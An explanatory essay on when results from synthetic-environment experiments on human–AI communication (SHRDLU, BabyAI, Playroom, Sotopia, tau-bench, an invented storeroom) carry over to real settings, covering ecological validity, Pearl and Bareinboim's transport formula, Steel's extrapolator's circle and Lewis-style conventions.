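# External validity of synthetic-environment experiments on human–AI communication

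## What a synthetic-environment experiment is

A synthetic environment is a world, built in software or written as a scripted scenario, whose objects, rules and outcomes the experimenter specifies. Researchers have used such worlds for more than fifty years to study how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems communicate. In one experiment, a person types commands to a program that moves toy blocks on a screen. In another, a customer-service program handles a complaint from a fictional customer. The experimenter knows everything about the world and can tell after each exchange whether it succeeded.

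The target setting is the real situation about which the experimenter wants to draw a conclusion, such as a warehouse, a call centre or a kitchen. Readers of the results usually care about this setting rather than the synthetic environment. Whether the conclusion also holds there depends a good deal on exactly what the experimenter built.

In an invented example, a person directs a software assistant in a storeroom that exists only on a screen. The storeroom contains 12 objects, all of them on a list, and the person can use only a fixed vocabulary of object names, colours, sizes and a few verbs. In each round the experimenter shows the person one object, and the round counts as a success if the assistant fetches it. The experimenter randomly assigns each person one of two assistants. Assistant A acts at once on every instruction; if "bring the red box" fits three boxes, it takes one of them.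 Assistant B first asks one question when an instruction fits several objects, and otherwise does exactly what A does. The success rate is 60% with A and 80% with B.

Given enough rounds, it is hard to dispute that asking the question caused the extra 20 percentage points in the invented storeroom, because the assistants were assigned at random. The whole gain comes from instructions that fitted several objects, since A and B behave alike on all the others. A company with a real storeroom cannot tell from the two percentages alone whether its own assistant should ask questions too.

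### Four things that may be simulated

An experimenter can simulate the world, the human, the AI system or the consequences while keeping the rest real. Simulating the world means replacing rooms, goods and records with software or a written scene. Simulating the human means having a program play the person's part. Older programs followed hand-written rules. Today the program is often a language model prompted or trained for the part, which researchers call a simulated user.

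The AI system can also be simulated. In the Wizard-of-Oz method, a hidden person, the "wizard", plays a machine that nobody has built yet. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, describe how the wizard reads what the user types and translates it into something a computer can execute, such as a database query. Ideally, the user believes a machine is answering, because people adjust their language to whoever is listening. De Vries and colleagues doubt that users are still easily convinced, because the wizard needs time to carry out each request and the delay reveals that a person is involved.

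The consequences of a mistake also differ, since a wrong box loses a point in the invented storeroom but may lead to a missed delivery and an argument with the driver in a real one.

The storeroom experiment simulates the world and the consequences but uses a real person and a working assistant. Replacing the person with a language model might change the percentages a lot or not at all. A reader who learns only that the study was "a simulation" cannot tell whether a person or a language model played the human role.

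### From the blocks world to the simulated customer

The older name for such a place is "micro-world", which comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Minsky and Papert (1970) used it in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a request for funding from the research agency of the US Department of Defense. They illustrated it with an engineer who analyses a physical system by first telling himself a fairy tale in which all parts are perfectly rigid and there is no friction. His equations then give infinite resistance at one frequency. This is absurd, but he keeps the answer because it suggests that the real system has a resonance nearby. He then builds a second model with damping and studies it around that frequency.

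A year later, Minsky and Papert (1971) repeated the story in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. They again admitted that almost every statement about a micro-world "would be literally false if asserted about the real world", but they still wanted a whole collection of these worlds. In their story, the engineer uses the simple model to decide where to look next and never reports the infinite resistance as a finding.

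The best-known micro-world is the blocks world, a table top with coloured blocks and pyramids. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*, described a program for it that became famous as SHRDLU. The work was published as a book in 1972. According to *SHRDLU the Robot*, a web page about the program, a computer simulated both the robot arm and the table, while a real person typed instructions at a keyboard. If the program could not work out what a sentence meant from context and its knowledge of the blocks, it asked the person. In the standard demonstration, the person tells it to grasp the pyramid, and it replies that it does not understand which pyramid the person means. In this respect, SHRDLU was an early Assistant B. Critics later called the blocks world too bare to demonstrate any understanding, but the design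 remained in use.

Psychologists built microworlds to watch people make decisions, and those people had no AI system to talk to. *The logic of failure* (Dörner, 1990) reports numerous experiments in which subjects dealt with a computer-simulated small town, economy or developing country.

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) replaces the human teacher with a hand-written bot. Its world is a flat grid with balls, boxes, keys and doors, and the learning program, or agent, sees only the seven-by-seven patch of cells in front of it. A small grammar produces every instruction, such as "put the blue key next to the green ball", and can combine a few dozen words into about 25 billion billion instructions. The bot does not read the instructions, because the software gives it their structure directly. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues present the bot as a substitute and hope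 that work with it will make it practical to use a human teacher instead.

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) instead started with data from people playing together. Its "Playroom" is a set of three-dimensional virtual rooms with toys and furniture, randomly rearranged for each episode. One player, the setter, received a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something in the room" and made up an instruction that fit it. The other, the solver, carried it out, and the pair had two minutes for the whole episode. The group collected 610,608 episodes containing 320,144 different setter utterances. They trained agents to imitate the players, then had a learned agent take the human's role in further training because training agents live with people was "presently impractical". Finally, people judged the agents by watching videos or playing with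 them.

In two recent environments, a language model plays the human's part. Sotopia (2023) places characters with private goals in a social scene, such as haggling over a price, and a language model rates how the conversation went. In tau-bench (2024), a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight, and the AI system under test must follow the company's rules and leave the correct entries in a database.

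| Environment | World | Human | AI system | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHRDLU (1972) | simulated blocks | real | working program | simulated |
| Dörner's scenarios (1990) | simulated town or country | real | none | simulated |
| BabyAI (2018) | simulated grid | hand-written bot | agent in training | pass or fail from software |
| Playroom (2020) | simulated rooms | real, later also a learned agent | agent in training | simulated; people rate the agent |
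| Sotopia (2023) | written scene | language model | language model | ratings |
| tau-bench (2024) | simulated records | language model | working system | check of the final database |
| Storeroom (invented) | simulated shelves | real | working program | a point won or lost |

The world and the consequences are artificial in every row. The column that has changed most since 1972 is the one for the human.

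### Why researchers build them

Control is the reason researchers give most often. Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, imagines a household robot that helps its owner assemble furniture. The owner sends it to another room for a box cutter, and it shouts back to ask which drawer to look in. Schlangen argues that such a robot would be useful but a bad measuring instrument. It was far beyond the technology of the day, and even a working one would not isolate language from the other skills the job requires. If it came back without the box cutter, it might have misunderstood the request or failed to open the drawer. He prefers constructed activities with a clear beginning and end, in which the players pursue a set goal mainly through language.

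A constructed world also has defined right answers. BabyAI includes a verifier, software that checks whether the agent's actions fulfil the instruction. This is possible because the grammar gives every sentence one exact meaning. For example, "go to a red door" means that any red door will do. In the Playroom, one round shows how the chosen meaning can decide whether the solver succeeds. The setter looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table", but the solver lifted a blue keyboard beside the same table. The Interactive Agents Group count the round as a success because the prompt only required something to be lifted. Under the storeroom's rule, where one particular object is right, the round would have been a failure, and a clarifying question would have prevented it. Under the Playroom's rule, that question would have wasted time.

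Synthetic environments are also cheaper. Learning methods like those Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues tested need hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, or millions of judgements of the agent's behaviour, and few laboratories can pay people to provide that many. The BabyAI grid runs at over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop, and anyone can download it and repeat the experiment. Mistakes are also harmless, whether an agent misreads an instruction in the grid or Dörner's subjects ruin a simulated town.

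Control and known answers help to show what caused a result. Speed and low cost allow more rounds, which make the result more precise, but even a million extra rounds in the invented storeroom would only improve the estimate of the success rate in that storeroom.

Dörner and Brehmer (1993), in *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds*, present the method as an escape from the "narrow straits of the laboratory" on one side and the "deep blue sea of the field study" on the other. A traditional laboratory task is too simple to resemble governing a town, while in a real town too much happens at once to tell what caused what. The microworld lies in between. The psychologist Funke, who reports their argument, is more guarded, and writes only that microworlds "seem to possess" ecological validity, according to their proponents. His caution is reasonable. A simulated town is surely richer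 than a button-pressing task, but richness alone is not evidence that people run it as they would run a real one.

### Internal, external and ecological validity

Internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that its treatment caused its result. The invented storeroom experiment has high internal validity because of its random assignment. External validity is the degree to which a study's conclusion holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. A study can have internal validity without external validity. For example, Assistant B's question may have caused the gain on the screen but not help a warehouse crew.

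Researchers use the term "ecological validity" less consistently. De Vries and colleagues treat it as a special case of external validity, the degree to which findings generalise to naturally occurring situations. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, found psychologists applying it to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, often without defining it. One of the clearer definitions they quote comes from the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who considered a study ecologically valid to the extent that subjects experience the environment as having the properties the investigator supposes it to have. By that standard, a crude storeroom could be more valid than a lifelike one if participants treated the lifelike one as a puzzle to beat.

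The term "ecological validity" originally had a much narrower meaning. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it in the mid-twentieth century for the correlation between a sensory cue and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain it with the example of guessing a stranger's age. Hair colour, skin and posture each correlate with age to some extent, and that correlation is the cue's ecological validity. On this definition, only cues have ecological validity, so an experiment as a whole cannot be rated high or low on it.

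Brunswik objected that experimenters set these correlations to values rarely found in nature. In the rat experiments of his day, food might always be behind the black door and never behind the white one. Door colour then predicted food perfectly, whereas most cues outside the laboratory are right only some of the time. The invented storeroom has the same problem. When an instruction fits three boxes, the assistant has no other information about which one is meant, so the number of matching objects perfectly predicts whether it needs to ask. In a real storeroom, a colleague who hears "the red box" may know from a glance or from the morning's orders which of several red boxes is meant.

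Brunswik's remedy, representative design, was to define the situations of interest and then draw the experimental situations from them, as a pollster draws voters from a population. *Keep it real*, an essay on experimental control in cognitive neuroscience, recalls his charge that psychology has a "double standard" because researchers sample their subjects to generalise to a population but generally do not sample their tasks and stimuli. An experiment with a thousand participants in the invented storeroom would still sample only one storeroom. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond went further and wanted to drop the phrase "real world" altogether, because it lets researchers avoid saying which part of the world they mean. That seems right, so any claim about external validity needs to name its target setting.

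### Five common departures from real use

De Vries and colleagues give a reader something to check. They include Dzmitry Bahdanau, who also co-wrote *BabyAI*, and BabyAI is among their examples. Their ideal study has four steps: find people who would benefit from doing a task through language, record them doing it with a wizard, train a model on the recordings, and let people from the same population judge the model. They then name five ways in which published datasets commonly depart from this:

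- synthetic language, which a grammar or a template produces
- artificial tasks, such as guessing games that nobody would bring to a computer
- data from people who are not the prospective users
- scripts and priming, which steer what people ask for and how they word it
- single-turn interfaces, which stop after one question

The best evidence concerns the prospective users, because two datasets allow their questions to be compared with questions other people wrote. VQA contains more than 750,000 questions about pictures and was partly inspired by the goal of helping blind people. Sighted crowd workers wrote the questions, with instructions to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, collected questions from blind people, who took the photographs with their own phones. Answering 21% of those questions required reading text in the picture, and many photographs were too poor to support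 any answer. Existing models struggled with the new data, perhaps for these reasons.

For scripts, de Vries and colleagues argue from examples. In MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about hotel and restaurant bookings, one user types "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese", closely following the prompt on the screen. Most people would probably say "Chinese restaurant". The script also limits each search to two attempts and finishes one booking before starting the next, so no customer reconsiders the restaurant because of the train times. We can only guess how much this harms a system trained on the data. For single turns, a figure is available from one small set of conversations with a database, in which 36% of the questions depended on what had come before.

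De Vries and colleagues accept artificial tasks as a way to try out new ideas about learning. They object mainly to research that pursues small improvements on these tasks, because nobody can tell whether such improvements will carry over to a real application. They also criticise the many tests that supply the correct conversation up to the last turn and grade only the next reply, because these tests cannot show whether a system recovers from its own mistakes.

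The paper dates from 2020, when talking to software in whole sentences was still unusual. Prospective users are now easy to find, but Sotopia and tau-bench use a language model instead.

The invented storeroom differs from real use in at least three of the ways listed. Its language is synthetic, its participants pursue a goal someone else chose, and they don't need any experience of working in a storeroom. It does allow more than one turn, which Assistant B needs in order to ask its question.

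## How a result is carried from a simulated world to a real one

The company with the real storeroom wants to know whether its own assistant should ask questions. To get an answer from the invented experiment, it has to reason roughly like this:

1. In the simulated storeroom, asking a question raised the success rate by 20 percentage points.
2. The real storeroom differs from the simulated one in several respects.
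3. None of these differences changes the effect of asking, or the company knows which ones do and has allowed for them.
4. So asking would raise the success rate in the real storeroom by a certain amount.

Random assignment supports the first step but not the third, where most of the difficulty lies. In the third step, a difference between the simulated and real worlds matters only if it is an effect modifier, meaning a feature of people or settings that changes the size or sign of a treatment's effect. The colour of the real shelves is probably not an effect modifier, but whether people can see the shelves when the assistant asks them something may well be.

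### What can differ

In a 1963 book quoted in Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014), Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked which "populations, settings, treatment variables, and measurement variables" an effect generalises to. The educational psychologist Lee Cronbach later used almost the same list: units, treatments, observations and settings. These correspond to the people, treatments, outcomes and settings in the definition of external validity.

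The invented storeroom differs from a real one in its participants, outcome, treatment and setting. Its participants need not know the work, and its outcome is a point instead of an on-time delivery. The treatment has the same name in both places, but in the invented storeroom it is a line of text on a quiet screen, while in the real one it is a loudspeaker in a noisy aisle. The setting covers everything else, from the lighting to the number of people talking at once.

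It also helps to know whether a feature varied within the experiment. If some participants had worked in a storeroom before and others had not, the experimenter can compare the two groups, and a target with more experienced people is just a different mix of them. But if everyone sat in silence, the data contain nothing about noise, and the experimenter would have to build a noisy version or learn about noise some other way.

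The date of a study is easy to overlook because it is the same for every participant. Writing about the internet's growing role in politics and society, Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that findings about social life go out of date when their subject changes quickly, and that this may be a large source of error. People's habits with conversational AI have probably changed just as fast, so a result from a few years ago may no longer hold even if the physical setting is the same.

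### Several simulated worlds instead of one

Researchers can test whether these possible differences matter by varying the simulated world. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning in Dialogue* (Walker, 1995) did this with conversations between two programs. Walker first studied recordings of 55 real conversations from a radio show about personal finance. About 12% of the utterances were redundant, because the listener had already heard the information or could have worked it out. She suspected that speakers repeat themselves because listeners have limited memory and do not draw every conclusion. Recordings could give only weak evidence for this, so she built a simulation, Design-World, in which she could set the size of the programs' memory.

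In Design-World, two programs furnish a two-room house. Each has 12 pieces of furniture worth between 10 and 56 points, and the two must agree on every piece they place. Some programs only make a proposal, such as putting the green rug in the study. Others first tell their partner what the rug is worth, although the partner has had this information from the start. Walker tested these strategies in programs with small, medium and large memories. In the standard version of the task, the partners lost only the points for the step where they made a mistake. She also ran a more demanding version, in which they did well only if they also agreed on the reasons for their choices.

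In the standard version, reminders made no difference to programs with small memories, because the reminders pushed out other useful information. When Walker deducted 10 points for each extra message, the reminders did harm. In the version that required shared reasons, they helped the same programs a great deal, even with that deduction.

Walker then had to answer a general objection to such work. Hanks and colleagues, whom she quotes, had warned in 1993 against "experimentation in the small". They wanted experimenters to show that their results extend beyond "the particular agent, world, and problem specification", that the solution still works in a larger and more complex world, and that the findings help someone design a more realistic system. Walker's reply covers the tasks, the agents and their behaviour:

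- She had varied the tasks by features that almost any joint task has, such as how much the partners must agree on and how much a mistake costs.
- Her agents used a model of memory that reproduces some well-known results on human memory.
- The strategies came from real conversations, and she could find the same kinds of redundancy in several other collections of dialogue.

The argument about tasks is the most convincing. It identifies the need for shared reasons as an effect modifier, and designers can check whether their own tasks have that need. The argument about agents is weaker. The memory model matches people's performance in remembering word lists, but nobody had systematically tested people on the furniture task. Walker assumed people would fall in the middle of her range.

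She also expected her results to extend to conversations between people and computers, because her programs were modelled on people. However, the two partners in her experiments always had the same memory limits as each other, whereas a person and a computer have very different ones. Her pilot studies suggested that a strategy that is useless between equals may help when one partner remembers more than the other. Designers of AI assistants can therefore use Design-World's finding that the value of a reminder depends on the task, but should be much more careful about assuming that the strategy that won there would also win between a person and an assistant.

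### The transport formula

Walker argued in words that her results should generalise. Pearl and Bareinboim asked exactly when such a generalisation is valid. They complain that the literature on external validity consists mostly of "threats", or things that may go wrong, and rarely states conditions under which a result does carry over. They suspect that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" partly because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

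Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in every age group. New York has an older population, so the average effect there may differ. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, nobody needs a second trial. It is enough to take the results from Los Angeles and weight them by the age groups of New York:

`P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)`

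The symbols have the following meanings:

- `y` is the outcome. In the storeroom it is a success.
- `x` is the treatment, here Assistant A or Assistant B.
- `do(x)` means that somebody sets the treatment, as an experimenter does. This differs from observing which treatment people choose, since careful workers might prefer B and succeed more often anyway.
- `z` is the kind of case, such as an age group.
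- `P` is a probability in the study, and `P*` is a probability in the target.
- The vertical bar means "given", so `P(y | do(x), z)` is the probability of success in the study with assistant `x` in cases of kind `z`.
- "Sum over z" means doing the multiplication for each kind of case and adding up the results.

Transport means calculating an effect in the target setting from an effect measured elsewhere, under stated assumptions. The success rates come from the experiment. The shares, `P*(z)`, come from observing the target, which is usually much easier than running an experiment there. The effect of asking is the difference between the results for B and A.

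The invented storeroom needs one more detail before the formula applies. In each round the experimenter shows the person a picture of an object. In one round out of five, the picture gives no sense of scale, so the person cannot tell how large the object is. If Assistant B then asks whether to bring the large one or the small one, the person has to guess, and these guesses do slightly more harm than good. In the other rounds the person can answer. Suppose that the results were as follows, averaged over clear and ambiguous instructions:

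| Kind of round | Success with A | Success with B | Effect of asking | Share in the simulation | Share in the real storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User can answer | 60% | 86% | +26 points | 80% | 30% |
| User cannot answer | 60% | 56% | −4 points | 20% | 70% |

With the simulation's shares, B succeeds in 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 56 = 80% of rounds. A succeeds in 60%, so B's gain is again 20 points.

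In the real storeroom, people often pass on a request from somebody else and do not know the details. An observer there finds that only 30% of the requests come from people who could answer a question. The formula gives B a success rate of 0.3 × 86% + 0.7 × 56% = 65%. A stays at 60%, so the gain falls to 5 points. The gain falls only because the mix of users is different, since the assistants and the effect of a question on each kind of user are unchanged.

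### What the formula assumes

The main assumption is that the effect within each kind of case is the same in both places. To check it, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and add a square pointing to each variable that may arise differently in the two populations. In the two-city example, a square points to age, because something makes New Yorkers older. No square points to the outcome, which means they assume that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

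The formula holds if `z`, together with the treatment, blocks every path from a square to the outcome after the arrows into the treatment are removed. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a `z` "S-admissible". Someone who puts squares on every variable has no reason to think the two places have anything in common, and so cannot carry any result over. In the storeroom, if noise kept workers who knew the answer from hearing the question, a square would have to point to the outcome.

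`z` must also be the real effect modifier, because using a proxy can lead to the wrong conclusion. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it tends to go with age, which does. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles and learn languages earlier, the original result applies without adjustment, but if they are older, it may not. No statistical analysis of the skill data can distinguish these two cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

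Something similar could happen in the storeroom if the experimenter recorded only the length of each instruction. In the simulation, short instructions might come mostly from people who do not know the size, whereas in a real storeroom they might come from people who know what they want but are in a hurry. Weighting by the share of short instructions would then make the gain look smaller than it is.

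Instruction length would have another defect, because the assistant can change the share of short instructions. After a few rounds with B, people may notice that it will ask about the size anyway, and stop stating the size. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula is wrong when the treatment affects `z`, because the weights must then be the shares that would arise under each treatment. A company may not know those shares until it has installed the assistant. Sometimes it can estimate them from people in the target who already use a similar system, if no hidden factor affects both the choice of system and `z`.

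Finally, `x` and `y` must refer to the same things in the study and the target. The formula corrects for a different mix of cases, but not for variables that mean different things in the two settings. For example, questions might be typed in the study but spoken in the target, or the outcome might be points on a screen in the study but deliveries that leave on time in the target.

### When the target contains cases nobody simulated

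The calculation for the real storeroom also relied on overlap, the condition that every kind of case in the target setting occurs in the experiment. The experiment can include kinds of cases that never occur in the target setting, because they get a weight of zero.

Suppose the observer counts again, more carefully, and finds that the person could answer a question in 25% of requests and could not in 55%. The remaining 20% ask for several things at once, such as everything for the afternoon delivery. The experimenter always showed one object at a time, so the study has no results for these requests. A question might clear up the whole request, or the assistant might act on the answer and forget the other items.

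The familiar requests contribute 0.25 × 26 − 0.55 × 4 = 4.3 points to the total effect. Suppose the company knows from its current assistant, which works like A, that 60% of the new kind of request succeed. Assistant B could fail at all of them, a loss of 60 points, or succeed at all of them, a gain of 40. These requests make up a fifth of all requests, so they contribute between −12 and +8 points. The total effect of asking is therefore between −7.7 and +12.3 points, and the company does not know whether asking would help or hurt.

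If the 60% were also unknown, the range would run from −15.7 to +24.3. A statistical model could still produce a single number, but only by assuming something about the requests for several objects.

It is better to state that assumption openly. If the company believes that the effect on the new requests, those for several objects, lies between the two effects it has seen, −4 and +26, then the total effect lies between 3.5 and 9.5 points and asking helps. The company can also work backwards from a total of zero, which shows that asking does harm overall only if its effect on the new requests is below −21.5 points. Somebody who knows the storeroom may be able to judge how likely that is, and a small trial with only those requests could test it.

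### What different claims demand

The company may not need to know the exact size of the effect. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's successful extrapolation*, points out that some kinds of extrapolation are much harder than others. The same experiment can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for an ambitious one. Roughly in order of difficulty, the claims are:

| Claim | Example from the invented storeroom | What it requires of the target |
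|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Asking can raise the success rate | nothing |
| Mechanism | Asking works by singling out one of several objects | that the same steps occur there, if the claim is to explain anything there |
| Direction | Asking would help in the real storeroom | that the gains there outweigh the losses |
| Ranking of systems | B would do better than all its rivals | that the order of the systems stays the same |
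| Size | Asking would add 5 points | the right shares, the same effect within each kind of case, and overlap |
| Fitness for deployment | The company should install B | all of this, and also outcomes and costs that the study did not measure |

A claim about the direction of an effect can be right even when the estimate behind it is far off. With only the two familiar kinds of request, asking helps as long as people can answer at least about 14% of the time. The observer's figure of 30% could therefore be quite wrong, and recommending questions would still be right. Political scientists have also studied this weaker goal of getting only the direction right. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, Slough and Tyson (2025) develop a formal framework for combining evidence across studies, in which agreement about the sign of an effect is central.

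Rankings change more easily. Suppose a third system, Assistant C, never asks but guesses better than A and succeeds 70% of the time with every kind of user. In the simulation, B ranks first with 80%, ahead of C with 70% and A with 60%. In the real storeroom, with 30% answerable requests, B falls to 65%, which is below C but still above A. A simulation can therefore rank AI systems in the wrong order even when each one really does improve on the baseline.

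The order of the claims is only approximate. If C did better than B with every kind of user, it would do better with any mix of users, even if the size of its advantage were unknown.

Showing that a system is fit for deployment requires the most evidence, because the claim is about what happens when people actually use it. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) makes a similar point about software meant to help developers build AI responsibly. In its example, study participants follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with such a tool. The artificial setting is a much more serious limitation if the researchers want to show that the tool is effective than if they only want to know whether people can use it. In the storeroom, the company would also want to know how long the questions take and how often workers ignore them, neither of which is measured by a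 success rate.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

An experiment can support claims about possibility and mechanism without closely resembling the real world, and some psychologists think critics of artificial experiments overlook this. Douglas Mook argued in a 1983 article, *In Defense of External Invalidity*, that people often criticise psychological studies for failing to generalise when the researchers never intended them to.

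A researcher may use a theory to predict what should happen in the laboratory, instead of predicting the real world from the laboratory. Suppose someone claims that people always describe objects well enough and that assistants fail only because they are bad at fetching. On this theory, asking a question should not help in the simulated storeroom either. A gain of 20 points there counts against the theory, even if the storeroom barely resembles a warehouse.

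Walker, for example, predicted that redundant remarks would always help programs with small memories. They did not, even in a simulated world she had built around her own account of memory. We can accept that the prediction failed there without believing anything about real furniture or real people.

Mook also finds artificial results interesting because they show what can happen, even if it rarely does. When researchers do generalise, the artificiality may strengthen their case. For example, if people misunderstand each other with only 12 objects and a fixed vocabulary, one might expect more misunderstanding in a full warehouse. But that argument depends on the assumption that a warehouse makes understanding harder rather than easier.

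Calder, Phillips and Tybout took a similar position in consumer research. In *Beyond External Validity* (1983), they argue that external validity is less important than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

This is a good defence of many simulated studies, but only as long as they keep to claims of this sort. A paper that tests a theory in a simulated storeroom and then advises companies to let their assistants ask questions is making a prediction about real storerooms, and that prediction needs the assumptions that Mook's researchers could do without. A successful laboratory test does not supply them, because someone still has to work out which conditions in the real storeroom the theory applies to.

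### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers who want to use a model to predict the real world face what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the "extrapolator's circle". They study a model, such as a rat or a pilot programme, because they cannot study the target well enough directly. To justify using the model, they must show that it resembles the target in the respects that matter for the effect. But if they knew that much about the target, they would hardly need the model. Trott explains this problem in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*.

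To prove that its workers respond to questions as the simulated people do, a company could run the experiment in its own workplace. It would then have its answer and no longer need the simulation.

The easiest approach is to assume that the model resembles the target until someone finds a reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott objects that it makes extrapolation easier to justify the less one knows, because people who know little about the model or the target will not know of any differences between them.

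Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers break the process into stages and compare the model with the target at the stages where an important difference is likely. They don't need to observe the whole process in the target. If a difference at an early stage would have to show up later, checking the later stage may be enough. *Models and mechanisms*, an article about animal research, proposes the same method when the model and the target differ in causally relevant ways.

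Steel's main example concerns aflatoxins, toxic compounds that cause cancer in rats. Researchers had not found the same effect in mice. In humans, exposure correlated with cancer, but a trial would have been unethical, so researchers needed another way to tell whether humans are more like rats or mice. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice broke the toxin down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. This and further evidence from human cells made the rat the better model, and nobody had to measure the effect on humans first.

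Human cells in the laboratory showed more of a certain kind of DNA damage than the cells of living rats, which suggested that the effect in humans might be at least as large as the effect in rats. Trott notes that a sceptic would also want to see rat cells tested under the same laboratory conditions.

When an instruction in the storeroom fits several objects, the assistant asks a question, the person hears it and knows the answer, and the answer narrows the choice to one object. The company could play recorded questions to a few workers and note how often their replies narrow the choice to one object. If this happens much less often than in the simulation, an earlier step has failed. If it happens equally often, the company has some evidence that asking will help, although it has not yet measured how many more orders will be correct.

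This also answers part of the worry that the transport formula is circular. The formula does require knowledge of the target, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this is more than one needs to study a single population. But the company can count answerable requests by hand in a week, without installing an assistant. It is harder to know that the effect within each kind of request is the same in the simulation and the company. Tracing the process or adjusting the simulation to data from real people can make that more plausible, but neither proves it. Circularity is therefore a bigger problem for claims about the size of the effect than for claims about its direction.

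Trott is less confident about the method in social science, where mechanisms are harder to identify and may change. An intervention can also change the system it enters. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Almost everyone benefited at first. But the second crop left little time for the harvest, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring poorer villagers, who lost wages. A study of the first harvest would have missed this. A one-afternoon trial of Assistant B could likewise miss workers learning over several months to leave the details out of their instructions.

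### Does failure in an easy world predict failure in a hard one?

People often trust bad results from simulations more than good ones. An assistant that cannot find the red box among 12 listed objects surely will not find it among 12,000, but one that succeeds with 12 might still fail with 12,000.

A system's failure in a simulation is reasonable evidence that it will fail at the real task, if the real task includes the same difficulty and nothing in the real setting compensates for it. For example, an assistant that confuses "left" with "right" on a tidy screen will probably do so in a warehouse as well.

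The second condition fails more often than one might think, because a simulation can remove help along with difficulty. An assistant might fail in a simulated workplace but cope in a real one, where it could consult the morning's orders as a human colleague does. Some failures also come from features of the simulation, such as a fixed vocabulary that no worker would use. A language model playing the user may make some tasks harder than a person would.

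The argument is much weaker when it concerns the benefit of a strategy, because an easy task may leave little room for improvement. If Assistant A already fetched the right object 99% of the time, Assistant B's questions could add at most one percentage point, however useful they might be elsewhere.

Walker's experiments contain two clearer counterexamples. At 10 points per message, reminders harmed programs with small memories in the standard furniture task but helped them when the partners had to agree on reasons. Stating an obvious consequence, such as that the green rug was no longer available once the partners had placed it, also harmed programs with small memories in the standard task. When Walker changed the rules so that a single mistake ruined the whole plan, this strategy no longer harmed them, and it clearly helped programs with medium and large memories.

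A designer who had tested these strategies only on the easy task might have dropped both. A company that finds clarifying questions do not help in a simple storeroom should therefore check, before giving up on them, whether mistakes there were common and serious enough to make asking worthwhile.

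## Explicit conventions in the laboratory and implicit norms in the field

In the invented storeroom, the experimenter fixed the vocabulary before the first round, so everyone knows what "red" and "box" mean. Workers in a real storeroom make up some of their vocabulary as they go along, and may call a long grey crate "the coffin". They also have unwritten norms about when it is acceptable to interrupt a colleague.

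A convention is a shared regularity that fixes what a signal means, such as a nickname. A norm is a shared expectation about what one may or ought to say or do, such as whether one may interrupt. Most simulated worlds have preset conventions and few norms, so an assistant can do well in them without being able to pick up either.

### How a signal gets its meaning

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis explained how a signal can have a meaning that nobody ever agreed on in words. The simplest version of his signalling game has two states of the world and two signals. Suppose, in another invented example, that a packer knows whether a sealed box contains glass or tools, and a carrier at the far end of the aisle does not. The packer can ring a bell once or twice. The carrier then puts the box on a padded trolley, which is right for glass, or sends it down a chute, which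 is right for tools. Two codes work perfectly:

| Contents | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | one ring | two rings |
| Tools | two rings | one ring |

A single ring is no better suited to glass than to tools. But once both workers use the first code, neither has a reason to change alone, because every box would then go the wrong way. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) summarise Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem among alternatives.

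The alternatives cause trouble when partners change. Suppose the packer and the carrier come from different warehouses, and each has used one of the two codes for years without a mistake. Every box goes the right way if their codes match and the wrong way if they don't. When both codes are equally common, such pairs average 50% success, and the carrier could do as well by ignoring the bell and guessing. Testing each worker with a partner from the same warehouse would have given 100%.

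People can also talk about their signals, which makes conventions easier to form. In a 1986 experiment by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, two people who could not see each other had the same 12 abstract figures. One of them, the director, had to get the other to put the figures in a certain order, and each pair did this six times. A director might at first describe a figure as somebody ice skating with two arms out in front, but by the end "the ice skater" was enough. Directors went from about 40 words per figure to fewer than ten. Their partners helped by asking questions, suggesting better descriptions and confirming that they had understood. Somebody who joined at the sixth trial would probably have found some of the short names puzzling.

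### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

If Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had printed a name under each figure, the pairs would have finished sooner, but the experiment would have measured only how well people use a convention somebody else made. It could not have shown how people form a convention, repair it after a misunderstanding, or renegotiate it when the old name also fits a new figure.

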